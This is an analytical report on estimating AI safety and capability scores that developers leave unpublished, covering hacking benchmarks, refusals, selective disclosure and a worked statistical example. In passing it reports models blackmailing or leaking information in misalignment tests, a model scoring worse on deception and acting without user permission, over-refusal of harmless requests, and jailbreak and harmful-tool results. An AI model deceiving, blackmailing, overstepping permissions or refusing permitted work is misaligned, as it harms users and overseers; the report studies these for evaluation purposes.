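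One favourable case for prediction is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model with three similar ones, which solved 17.5%, 25% and 27.5% of the exercises. The new model solved 25%, so the average of the other three, 23%, would have predicted its score to within 2 points. The report uses this kind of comparison to show that the model's abilities are in line with those already available. However, a score of 25% on 40 exercises has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could hardly have separated the four models.

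Predictions of hacking ability from past trends can fail, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. In February, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It then found that both models substantially exceeded this trend. At that rate, a model seven months ahead could complete tasks nearly three times as long as expected.

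These figures measure the error in a prediction based on release date. A prediction based on general scores might have been more accurate, because Mythos Preview could have been ahead of trend on everything. Comparing the model's general index with its hacking index would test this. In an example from Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. A large gap for hacking would mean that general scores were a poor predictor of the model's hacking ability.

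Hacking results are harder to predict than their connection with coding suggests, partly because many tests are too easy or too hard for the models in question. Scores were close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid much of the difference between the two models. On CyScenarioBench, a harder test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Models with very different levels of skill can all score zero, so a zero is little help in predicting how the next model will do.

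The second problem is a shortage of data. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found results on four hacking benchmarks for only two of the models it surveyed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Two models at the top of the range are not enough to estimate a correlation, let alone apply it to a smaller developer's model.

In biology, most of the evidence still concerns knowledge. It is much less certain how well general scores predict performance on longer practical tasks.

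### What refusals and safeguards change

A model can fail a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to take part. Suppose two models could each complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but one refuses half of the tasks. That model will score 30%, and a prediction based on its general capability scores will be far too high.

Refusals weaken the correlation between test scores and general capability even when they are unrelated to skill. If skill has a correlation of 0.85 with general capability, and refusals account for half the variance in test scores (on a log scale), that correlation falls to 0.60. The standard deviation of the prediction error then rises from 53% to 80% of what it would be if we always guessed the average score.

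There is little evidence on whether models' skill is related to how often they refuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots models' scores for hazardous biological capability against how often they refused harmful requests, and the two seem to be independent. *FUSE* (2026) reports tests of 12 models on biology and chemistry. Models with more hazardous knowledge tended to defend better against harmful requests (rank correlation 0.56, interval 0.02 to 0.88), but their harmful answers also tended to be more severe (0.47, interval −0.22 to 0.85). Neither correlation is reliable with only 12 models, but if the first is right, refusals could hide the most skill in the strongest models.

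Test designers can avoid much of this problem. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures dangerous capability with the WMDP questions, which are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. It also counts whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model writes. It measures compliance with dangerous requests separately.

Anyone predicting a missing result needs to know which version of the model the developer would have tested. General scores are a reasonable guide to what a model can do without its safeguards. To predict the public version's score, the analyst also needs an estimate of how often that version refuses. Even unreleased versions with the same name can differ. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, and the April version was much stronger.

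### Using the developer's other models

Capability predicts propensity poorly, and a model's developer may predict it better. In the expanded data, Wang and colleagues compared seven developers that each had at least three models. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in the misalignment ranks and 57% in the jailbreak ranks.

If an analyst uses about five earlier models to estimate a developer's average, these shares imply that the remaining standard deviation, as a fraction of what it would be when guessing the average for all models, is roughly 0.89 for misalignment and 0.72 for jailbreaks. With that many earlier models, an analyst could predict jailbreak results almost as well as one capability benchmark from another. But the data cover only 33 models and do not show why developers differ.

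A developer's average can also hide large changes from one model to the next. On AgentHarm, where 1 is safest, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.78 but its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 0.39, a drop of almost twice the standard deviation across all 18 models. By contrast, Amazon's two Nova models scored 0.75 and 0.76, and all three Mistral models were among the lowest four.

Adjusting an earlier result for the new model's greater capability is risky, because the relation between capability and safety varies between developers:

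| Developer | Correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks | Correlation with resisting jailbreaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.71 | 0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.59 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | −0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |

The averages, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 and 0.26. Individual rows are weak evidence, since four models in random order would give a correlation of exactly −1 about once in 24. Other evidence also suggests there is no general rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares a smaller and a larger model in each of two families, gpt-oss and Qwen3.6. The larger model behaved better in one family and worse in the other.

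*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores models separately for capability and for avoiding physical and social harm, and it found very little difference in harm avoidance between more and less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. With results like these, the best first guess for a new model's safety score is its predecessor's score, unadjusted, with a wide interval to allow for cases like Llama 3.3.

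### Using other safety tests

One safety test can predict another well if both measure nearly the same behaviour. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, which both measure compliance with harmful requests. That correlation would leave 69% of the standard deviation unexplained, but its interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the unexplained share could be anywhere from 24% to 98%.

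AgentHarm scores barely predicted results on blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of 0.13. They were also unrelated to scores on R-Judge, which measures how well a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. That correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. An early sample of seven models had given −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two kinds of safety. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Much of any strong correlation found in only seven published results is therefore likely to be chance.

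A published result on over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, may also help with prediction. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores usually had worse over-refusal scores. Wang and colleagues found no such pattern for AgentHarm, so the relation may hold only for simple question-and-answer tests.

In the data from Desai and colleagues, a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI judge, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the warnings about their effects, o4-mini's rate of using them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

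For some behaviours, even a nearly identical test would leave a lot of uncertainty. The blackmail and leaking scenarios in the misalignment test use the same method and models, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.54. If we used a model's blackmail rate to predict how often it leaks information, the standard deviation of the prediction error would still be 84% of what it would be without the blackmail rate.

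## Which results AI developers publish, and what their silence shows

Results on related tests often predict a missing safety score only to within a wide range. The lack of a published result may narrow that range, but how much depends on why the result is missing and how often developers publish results of that kind.

### Why a result may be absent

Trial reviewers can often learn from a protocol or registry entry whether the researchers planned to measure an outcome. AI developers rarely publish a list of planned tests, so an analyst usually has to consider several explanations for a missing result.

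| Reason | Likely effect on the missing value |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | None, unless the developer avoided the test because it expected a bad score |
| The result was unfavourable | Worse than predicted |
| The developer withheld it for security | None if it withholds all such results; otherwise the model may be more dangerous than predicted |
| Only a government received it | Little, if all the developer's models go through the same confidential testing |
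| A harder test has replaced this one | Probably close to the maximum score |

A developer may skip a test because it expects the model to do badly. If tested, the model would then probably score lower than predicted from its other results, even though the developer has no result to withhold.

A missing score is most clearly not a bad sign when developers have replaced the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without published scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Several leading models had already scored above 90 on MMLU, so it could no longer distinguish the best models, and developers had moved to harder tests. The missing MMLU scores are almost certainly high, so lowering a prediction because they are missing would make it less accurate.

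Security is a reason to withhold results mainly when tests measure dangerous capabilities. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting checklist, developers may leave out examples for fear of revealing something sensitive. This concern explains missing details better than it explains a missing overall score, since a single percentage would hardly help an attacker.

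It can also be unclear which results a developer would regard as unfavourable. A developer worried about alarming regulators would hide a high score on a hacking test, while one hoping to impress customers with its model's skill would hide a low one. The analyst has to decide which motive is more likely before adjusting the prediction up or down.

Results that go to a government sometimes become public later. For example, AISI has published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A missing report is more informative if AISI published results for the developer's earlier models and then stopped.

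### What developers publish

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. The announcements included 231 different benchmarks. For 63.2% of these, only one developer reported a score, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%.

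A benchmark that only one developer uses is little help in predicting other developers' scores, because there is almost no data on how it correlates with other tests. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they tested their own models on, and may have designed some of these around their models' strengths.

None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, resistance to attack or other safety problems. But Baack and colleagues looked only at press releases and blog posts, and developers usually put safety results in model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release. The finding therefore shows what developers advertise, and is only weak evidence of what they disclose elsewhere.

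*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collects 5,371 scores that developers reported for their own models. These scores fill only 10.3% of a matrix of 354 model versions by 148 benchmarks.

Few published scores have an independent check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results from developers and outside testers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons. This disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because two extra correct answers on a 30-question test like AIME 2025 are enough to create a gap of that size.

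Different settings may explain many of the other disagreements, but readers usually can't check. In the same data, 96.5% of results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. For the 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these details on average and the developers gave none.

They also found that developers were the only source for about 15% of the results on agentic benchmarks, but for under 1% on safety benchmarks. This is more encouraging for anyone predicting safety results, because most of the published safety scores they would use to fit a predictor come from outsiders, who have less reason to hide bad ones.

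Developers report little about the safety of their own models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 release reports from developers on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The scale ran from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside evaluations that covered the seven subjects, but included developers' reports even if they never mentioned these subjects.

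The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading AI agents, found a similar gap. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) reports that 25 of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had none from outside testing. Developers were much more open about what the agents could do. Many published safety information only about the language model an agent runs on, so some of the missing tests were probably never run.

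Published evaluations can also lack the context needed to judge them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered several topics. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was tested, 0.35 for how much access the evaluators had, and 0.15 for matters such as who chose and paid the evaluators.

### Do developers hide bad results?

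These surveys are good evidence that reporting is patchy, but much weaker evidence that it depends on how the results turned out, because a developer that never tested for bias would get the same grade as one that tested and hid a terrible result. In clinical trials, Chan and colleagues used protocols and unpublished data to compare reported outcomes with unreported ones, but no comparable study exists for AI developers.

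The most direct evidence comes from anonymous interviews in the social-impact study by Reuel and colleagues. An employee of a for-profit developer said that companies report nothing about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". This suggests that fear of bad publicity causes some of the gaps in reporting. But a company that avoids the subject whatever its figures are is not selecting on the result, so its figures could be better than average.

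Other interviewees gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff or good tests. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product or regulators require them.

A developer that stops reporting something deserves more suspicion than one that never reported it, because it has already shown that it can run the test. Meta's reporting on bias got the top grade for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but a 0 or 1 for the next four Meta models in the study. Bad results may not be the reason for this drop. One interviewee, whose employer the study does not name, said the political climate had led developers to downplay bias.

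*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, looked for signs of selection in benchmark scores. It compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight major labs had reported a score with ten on which none had. Models should look more capable on the first group if labs trained them for the benchmarks they report, or published only flattering scores.

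They did, but only by 0.12 units, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's estimated rate. When Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random instead, about one split in five gave a difference at least as large. This is some evidence against widespread gaming, but the test could easily miss a lab that hid one bad score. A benchmark counts as reported if any of the eight labs has ever published a score on it, so GPQA-Diamond would stay in the reported group even if several labs had withheld their scores.

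Howe tried to estimate how selectively developers report results, using published benchmark tables, but got contradictory answers. The public data therefore do not show whether developers hide bad results.

### When the published scores are too high

Selection can also distort the scores an analyst uses for the prediction. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how this happened on Chatbot Arena, the website behind the LMArena ratings. The site let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

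In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the score. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons instead of half. The researchers also submitted several versions to the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

Identical versions can get different scores by chance, so a developer that picks the highest score is partly selecting for luck. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the chance error in a score has a standard deviation of 0.3, in units where scores vary across models with a standard deviation of 1. The best score from ten identical versions will then be 0.46 too high on average. If another benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with this one, multiplying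 the score by the correlation gives a prediction that is on average 0.37 too high. The bivariate formula allows for chance error in the known score, but it assumes that such errors average zero, which is no longer true after the developer has picked the best score.

Developers can also publish scores from different versions of a model on different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A row of the score matrix then combines the best results of several models, so a prediction from that row does not describe any single model.

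A subtler problem is that developers may publish scores from favourable settings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The researchers ran each model with many instructions and compared the results with its published score. For most models, the published score was above the median of these results. The developers may not have intended this, since they could have reported the score from whichever instruction worked best during development.

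If all developers inflate their scores by about the same amount, the benchmark averages rise too, and a predictor can still rank the models correctly. It will predict roughly the score a developer would have published, which will be higher than the score an outside tester would find. If only some developers inflate their scores, their models will also look too good compared with the others.

### Accurate scores and missing ones

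Most developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond seem accurate. Epoch AI ran the test on the best available model from each of eight developers, seven of which had published their own score. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI found 84.5%. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick.

Epoch AI's results had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so this check could detect inflation in a single model's score only if it exceeded about four to six points. Averaging across the seven models gives a more precise estimate, with published scores 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's (95% interval from about −0.9 to 3.1). Large, systematic inflation on this benchmark is therefore unlikely, though developers may treat less popular benchmarks differently.

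Repeating a developer's published tests doesn't detect selective omission. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, publishes the five that went better than expected and hides the other five. An outsider who repeats the published tests will get the same results. The published scores are accurate, but they give much too good an impression of the hidden five.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that the published GPQA-Diamond score was accurate, but the model came out well behind the leading US models when CAISI added its own tests. This shows that an accurate published score can leave out a good deal, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek hid anything, because DeepSeek may never have run those extra tests.

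The eighth developer in Epoch AI's comparison, Mistral, had not published a GPQA-Diamond score for its Mistral Large model. An outside tester found 48.6%, which Mistral endorsed, and Epoch AI found 51.3%, the lowest score of the eight. But the model dated from July 2024 and most of the others were much newer, so the low score is not a good reason to think that Mistral was hiding it.

Lin and Lin have data on many more gaps that an outsider filled. They added scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on 13 of the benchmarks in their matrix. Adding only its repeats of scores that developers had already published moved models an average of 5.6 places in a ranking of 354. Adding all its scores, many of which filled gaps, moved them an average of 11.3 places. The larger move shows that the missing scores would have affected the ranking, but not that they were worse than expected,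 because models can move up as well as down.

### A test with scores hidden on purpose

A researcher who has a nearly complete matrix of scores can hide some of them and measure how much less accurate the estimates become. Lin and Lin did this with results for 30 older models from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. They kept a quarter, half or three quarters of the scores and used them to estimate each model's general ability. They then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the models' scores on held-out tasks.

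In one version, they chose the scores to keep at random. In another, they favoured high scores, so that a score one standard deviation above a task's average had 7.4 times the weight of an average score. They also tried the reverse, favouring low scores.

| Share of scores kept | Chosen at random | High scores favoured | Low scores favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
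| 75% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

With a quarter of the scores, favouring high ones reduced the correlation by about a third, and favouring low ones by more than half. When high scores were favoured, even three quarters of the data gave a worse ranking than a random quarter. A likely reason is that weak models then have scores mostly from tasks where they did unusually well, so they look closer to the strong models than they are.

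The correlations are low even with random gaps, so the exact losses may not apply to recent models and benchmarks. Each figure is also an average of only three random draws. Because Lin and Lin used complete results for the held-out tasks, the test measures how well the remaining scores rank the models, not how far a prediction would overestimate a score that someone hid because it was low.

The pattern of missing scores can make prediction much harder even if it has nothing to do with the results. Lin and Lin took the pattern of reported and missing scores from developers' reports and applied it to the BIG-bench scores, regardless of their values. The correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Much of the difficulty in predicting AI scores may therefore come from patchy reporting alone. Selective reporting is an additional problem of unknown size.

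### When silence is bad news

Economists have a theory of when buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose everyone knows that each AI developer has a test score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Developers can publish their scores at no cost but cannot falsify them. If readers assume that silent developers have average scores, they will guess 50, so every developer with a higher score will publish. The silent ones then average 25, and once readers realise this, developers with scores above 25 will publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

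Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman decides which facts about a product to reveal. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any missing fact is very unfavourable. The argument requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and that revealing it costs nothing.

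Both conditions often fail for AI evaluations. Outsiders usually do not know whether a developer ran a test, and a developer that did not run it cannot easily prove this. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which someone with evidence can pretend to have none. Unravelling then stops early, because readers cannot tell silent developers with bad results from those with no results. If there is an even chance that a developer ran the test, readers in the example should guess about 41 for a silent developer, which is not much worse than average.

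The chance that a test was inconclusive can also hide a bad result. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test of a product sometimes gives no clear answer. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. When the seller is silent, buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

Publishing may also take staff time or reveal something useful to competitors or attackers. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Jovanovic and Verrecchia with showing that such drawbacks lead those with results below some threshold to stay silent. Suppose the drawbacks are as bad for a developer as losing 10 points in readers' estimates. In the example, developers with scores below 20 will then stay silent, and readers should guess 10 for them. A developer with a score of exactly 20 does equally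 well either way, since 20 minus the 10-point loss is also 10.

Readers can infer less from silence when publishing has much larger drawbacks. If publishing a result on biological weapons would be too risky whatever the score, no developer will publish one, and readers should keep their original guess of 50. Silence for security reasons may therefore imply nothing about the result.

The theory also assumes that readers are suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment where a sender decided whether to reveal a private number to a receiver, who had to guess it if it was withheld. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly got feedback on their guesses.

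Developers have more reason to stay silent when readers are trusting. If readers always guess 50 for a silent developer, every developer with a score below 50 will stay silent, and the hidden scores will average 25. An analyst who knows that other readers are trusting should therefore guess lower than they do, but has no reason to assume the worst possible score.

For most AI benchmarks, a developer's silence is weak evidence of a bad result. Even the most popular benchmark appeared in fewer than half of the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, so omitting one is common. Silence about internal safety results for AI agents is also weak evidence, since 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had no such results published. Silence is stronger evidence when a developer has published the same safety test for each of its earlier models, or has promised to run it before every release.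 Readers can then be fairly sure that a result exists, and they should expect it to be worse than the ordinary prediction unless the test has become too easy or there is a convincing security reason for withholding the result.

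## Estimating a withheld safety result, step by step

To estimate a missing safety score, an analyst defines the result, judges whether the developer ran the test, chooses comparable models, predicts the score, allows for selective reporting, and reports several estimates with the assumption behind each.

In this invented example, a developer releases a model with strong capability scores but no result for a safety test on which 100 is the safest possible score. Outsiders have run the test on comparable models, whose scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 12. Across those models, the safety score correlates at 0.4 with a capability score. The new model's capability score is 1.5 standard deviations above their average.

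### Define the missing result

The same test can produce several scores, so the analyst has to say which one is missing. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model answering "unsafe" every time would get an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

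The choice of score also changes the prediction. In the same data, MMLU results had a correlation of 0.71 with R-Judge balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records labelled correctly. For a model 1.5 standard deviations above average on MMLU, the predicted score is about 1.1 standard deviations above average on the first measure but only 0.2 above on the second.

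The model version also matters. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, notes that one model may have many versions with different tools or safeguards. The checklist for Evaluation Cards by Reuel and colleagues covers whether the developer tested an earlier version without reporting it, and whether the published results came from a version other than the one released. In the example, the target is the score the public version would get with its safeguards on, under the test's official scoring.

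### Judge whether the developer ran the test

The analyst next estimates the probability that the developer ran this test, before considering what the developer's silence implies. The lack of a published score is weak evidence that nobody ran it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know how their models did on internal evaluations but keep much of this information private.

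The developer's record is a reasonable starting point. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to turn a short record into a probability, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A developer with no record gets a probability of 1/2, and one that published the test for all 18 of its earlier models gets 19/20, or 0.95. The analyst should then adjust for anything that has changed, such as the loss of the team that ran the test.

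Formal commitments can raise the probability that a developer ran a given test. Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to evaluate their most advanced models for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before release, they must send all relevant results to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. A signatory has therefore almost certainly tested its models' hacking ability, but it may not have used the benchmark the analyst cares about, because the Code does not prescribe specific ones.

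A safety result that is missing on launch day may still be published later. In the count reported by China Economic Review, 31 Chinese releases had a safety result, but only nine of them had one at or before launch.

Developers could settle the question by stating which tests they did not run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card on which developers would mark a model "resistant", "vulnerable" or "not tested" for some kinds of attack. Benchmark scores are optional, so a developer could confirm that it ran a test without publishing the score.

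### Choose comparable models

The comparison group should be models that outsiders have tested with the same scoring and similar settings. In the example, if developers publish only scores of 60 or more, an analyst who relies on those scores would calculate an average of 74.2 and a standard deviation of 9.1, instead of the true 70 and 12.

Models with similar results on other tests are the most useful for estimating the withheld result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect on BenchPress's predictions. But most of their benchmarks measure capability, and Wang and colleagues found that the developer seems to matter more for safety. An analyst should therefore include the developer's earlier models if outsiders have tested them.

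The comparison group may also have missing results. Two models in the data from Wang and colleagues had no valid AgentHarm score, so the researchers tried every possible pair of scores for them. The correlation between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.72 without these models and ranged from 0.46 to 0.78 with them. This check is easy to run and shows whether a few missing scores could change the prediction.

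### Predict the score

The ordinary prediction starts at the group's average and adds the correlation times the model's lead in capability, converted to points on the safety test:

$$70 + 0.4 \times 1.5 \times 12 = 77.2$$

The standard deviation of the prediction is

$$12\sqrt{1-0.4^2} = 11.0$$

The 95% interval runs from 55.6 to 98.8. Knowing the capability score raised the estimate by 7.2 points but reduced the standard deviation by only one point. The calculation treats the average, spread and correlation as exact, so an interval that allowed for error in them should be wider.

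A more capable model can be less safe even when capability and safety are positively correlated. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) describes how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more capable than OpenAI's earlier ones, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and was more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. A prediction based on its predecessor's safety results and its own higher capability would have been too favourable.

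### Add the effect of selection

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress test results that reveal inadequate safeguards. This is a good reason to consider selection, but the analyst still doesn't know how strong the selection is. The analyst has to assume a rule for which results are withheld, estimate the missing result under that rule, and then repeat the estimate under other rules.

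Suppose first that the developer certainly ran the test and publishes the result only if it is 60 or above. A score of 60 is 17.2 points, or 1.56 standard deviations, below the prediction. The chance of a lower score is 0.0589, and the height of the standard normal curve at that point is 0.1174. The formula for a truncated normal distribution gives the average hidden score:

$$77.2 - 11.0 \times \frac{0.1174}{0.0589} = 55.3$$

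Now suppose the developer may not have run the test. If the probability that it did is 0.95, silence can arise in two ways:

- The developer ran the test and hid a score below 60, with probability 0.95 × 0.0589 = 0.056.
- The developer did not run the test, with probability 0.05.

Given silence, the probability of a hidden bad score is 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.05) = 0.528. The estimate is a weighted average of the two cases:

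$$0.528 \times 55.3 + 0.472 \times 77.2 = 65.6$$

If the probability that the developer ran the test is 0.5, the same calculation gives a probability of only 0.056 for a hidden bad score, and the estimate is 76.0. Both figures assume that if the developer skipped the test, it had some reason other than expecting a bad score.

If instead the developer certainly ran the test and withholds any score below its own prediction, the average hidden score is 77.2 − 11.0 × 0.798 = 68.4. This is higher than 55.3 because the developer also withholds scores in the 60s and 70s under this rule.

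The analyst could also allow for the chance that the developer would cancel a model with a terrible result. In this example, assuming the developer would cancel any model that scored below 45 raises the average for scores hidden under the 60-point rule only from 55.3 to 55.7.

### Report a range of estimates

The results differ too much for a single number to represent them:

| Probability that the developer ran the test | Scores it withholds | Estimate | Chance of a score below 60 |
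|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Unrelated to the score | 77.2 | 6% |
| 0.5 | Below 60 | 76.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | Below 60 | 65.6 | 56% |
| 1 | Below 60 | 55.3 | 100% |
| 1 | Below the prediction | 68.4 | 12% |

The last column is often more useful than the estimate. In the third row, either the developer hid a bad score or nobody has measured the score, which is then probably decent. The estimate of 65.6 averages these two possibilities, but a score near 65 is less likely than one in the high 50s or the high 70s. Anyone who saw only the estimate might wrongly expect a mediocre result.

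In the table, raising the probability that the developer ran the test from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the estimate by more than 10 points, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 lowers it by another 10. Whether the developer ran the test is therefore the first question to investigate, because evidence that it did could change the conclusion more than a somewhat better capability score would.

### When the correlation is 0.9

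A higher correlation seems to make the estimate safer. With a correlation of 0.9, the prediction is 70 + 0.9 × 1.5 × 12 = 86.2, and the standard deviation is 12√(1 − 0.9²) = 5.2. A score below 60 would be at least five standard deviations below the prediction, with a probability of about one in 3.7 million.

If the prior probability that the developer ran the test is 0.95, and it withholds only scores below 60, the chance that it has withheld a bad score is about one in 190,000. The developer almost certainly didn't run the test, so the estimate stays at 86.2.

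This conclusion depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, where the analyst has no data. A few dozen comparable models are too few to tell whether a miss of 26 points happens once in a thousand cases or once in a million. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that BenchPress's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. To see how much this could matter, the analyst can repeat the calculation with a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. The figures below assume four degrees of freedom, a value not estimated from data.

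With this t-distribution and the same standard deviation of 5.2, the chance of a score below 60 is about one in 950, nearly 4,000 times higher than before. The next table gives the resulting estimates if the developer withholds scores below 60:

| Probability that the developer ran the test | Estimate with normal tails | Estimate with heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| 0.999 | 86.2 | 68.1 |
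| 1 | 59.0 | 50.8 |

At a probability of 0.95, the choice of tail hardly matters because the developer probably skipped the test under both distributions. At 0.999, the choice of tail changes the estimate by 18 points. With the original correlation of 0.4 and a probability of 0.95, heavier tails would change the estimate only from 65.6 to 65.3, because a score below 60 is not very unusual at that correlation.

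Heavier tails also helped in the trial simulations by Bujkiewicz and colleagues. The bivariate model with t-distributions still performed well for new trials unlike the past ones, while the normal version did worse. An analyst should therefore try both. If the analyst is certain that the developer ran the test but the model gives a hidden bad score almost no probability, the most likely explanation is a wrong assumption. The assumed correlation may be too high, or the developer may have withheld a good result for another reason, such as security.

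### Decisions the estimate can and cannot support

An estimate like this is good enough for deciding what to test first. A tester who has time for only one model has more reason to choose one with a 56% chance of scoring below 60 than one with a 6% chance. The estimate can also help a customer or regulator decide which questions to send to a developer. A wrong estimate does little harm here, because the test or the developer's answer will soon correct it.

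Prediction can also save time on capability tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five benchmarks could predict a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points, or 4.55 points using only cheap tests. Both figures are somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same data they used to measure the errors, and again counted known scores as having no error. Still, a tester could reasonably skip some capability tests and spend the time on safety tests, whose results are harder to predict.

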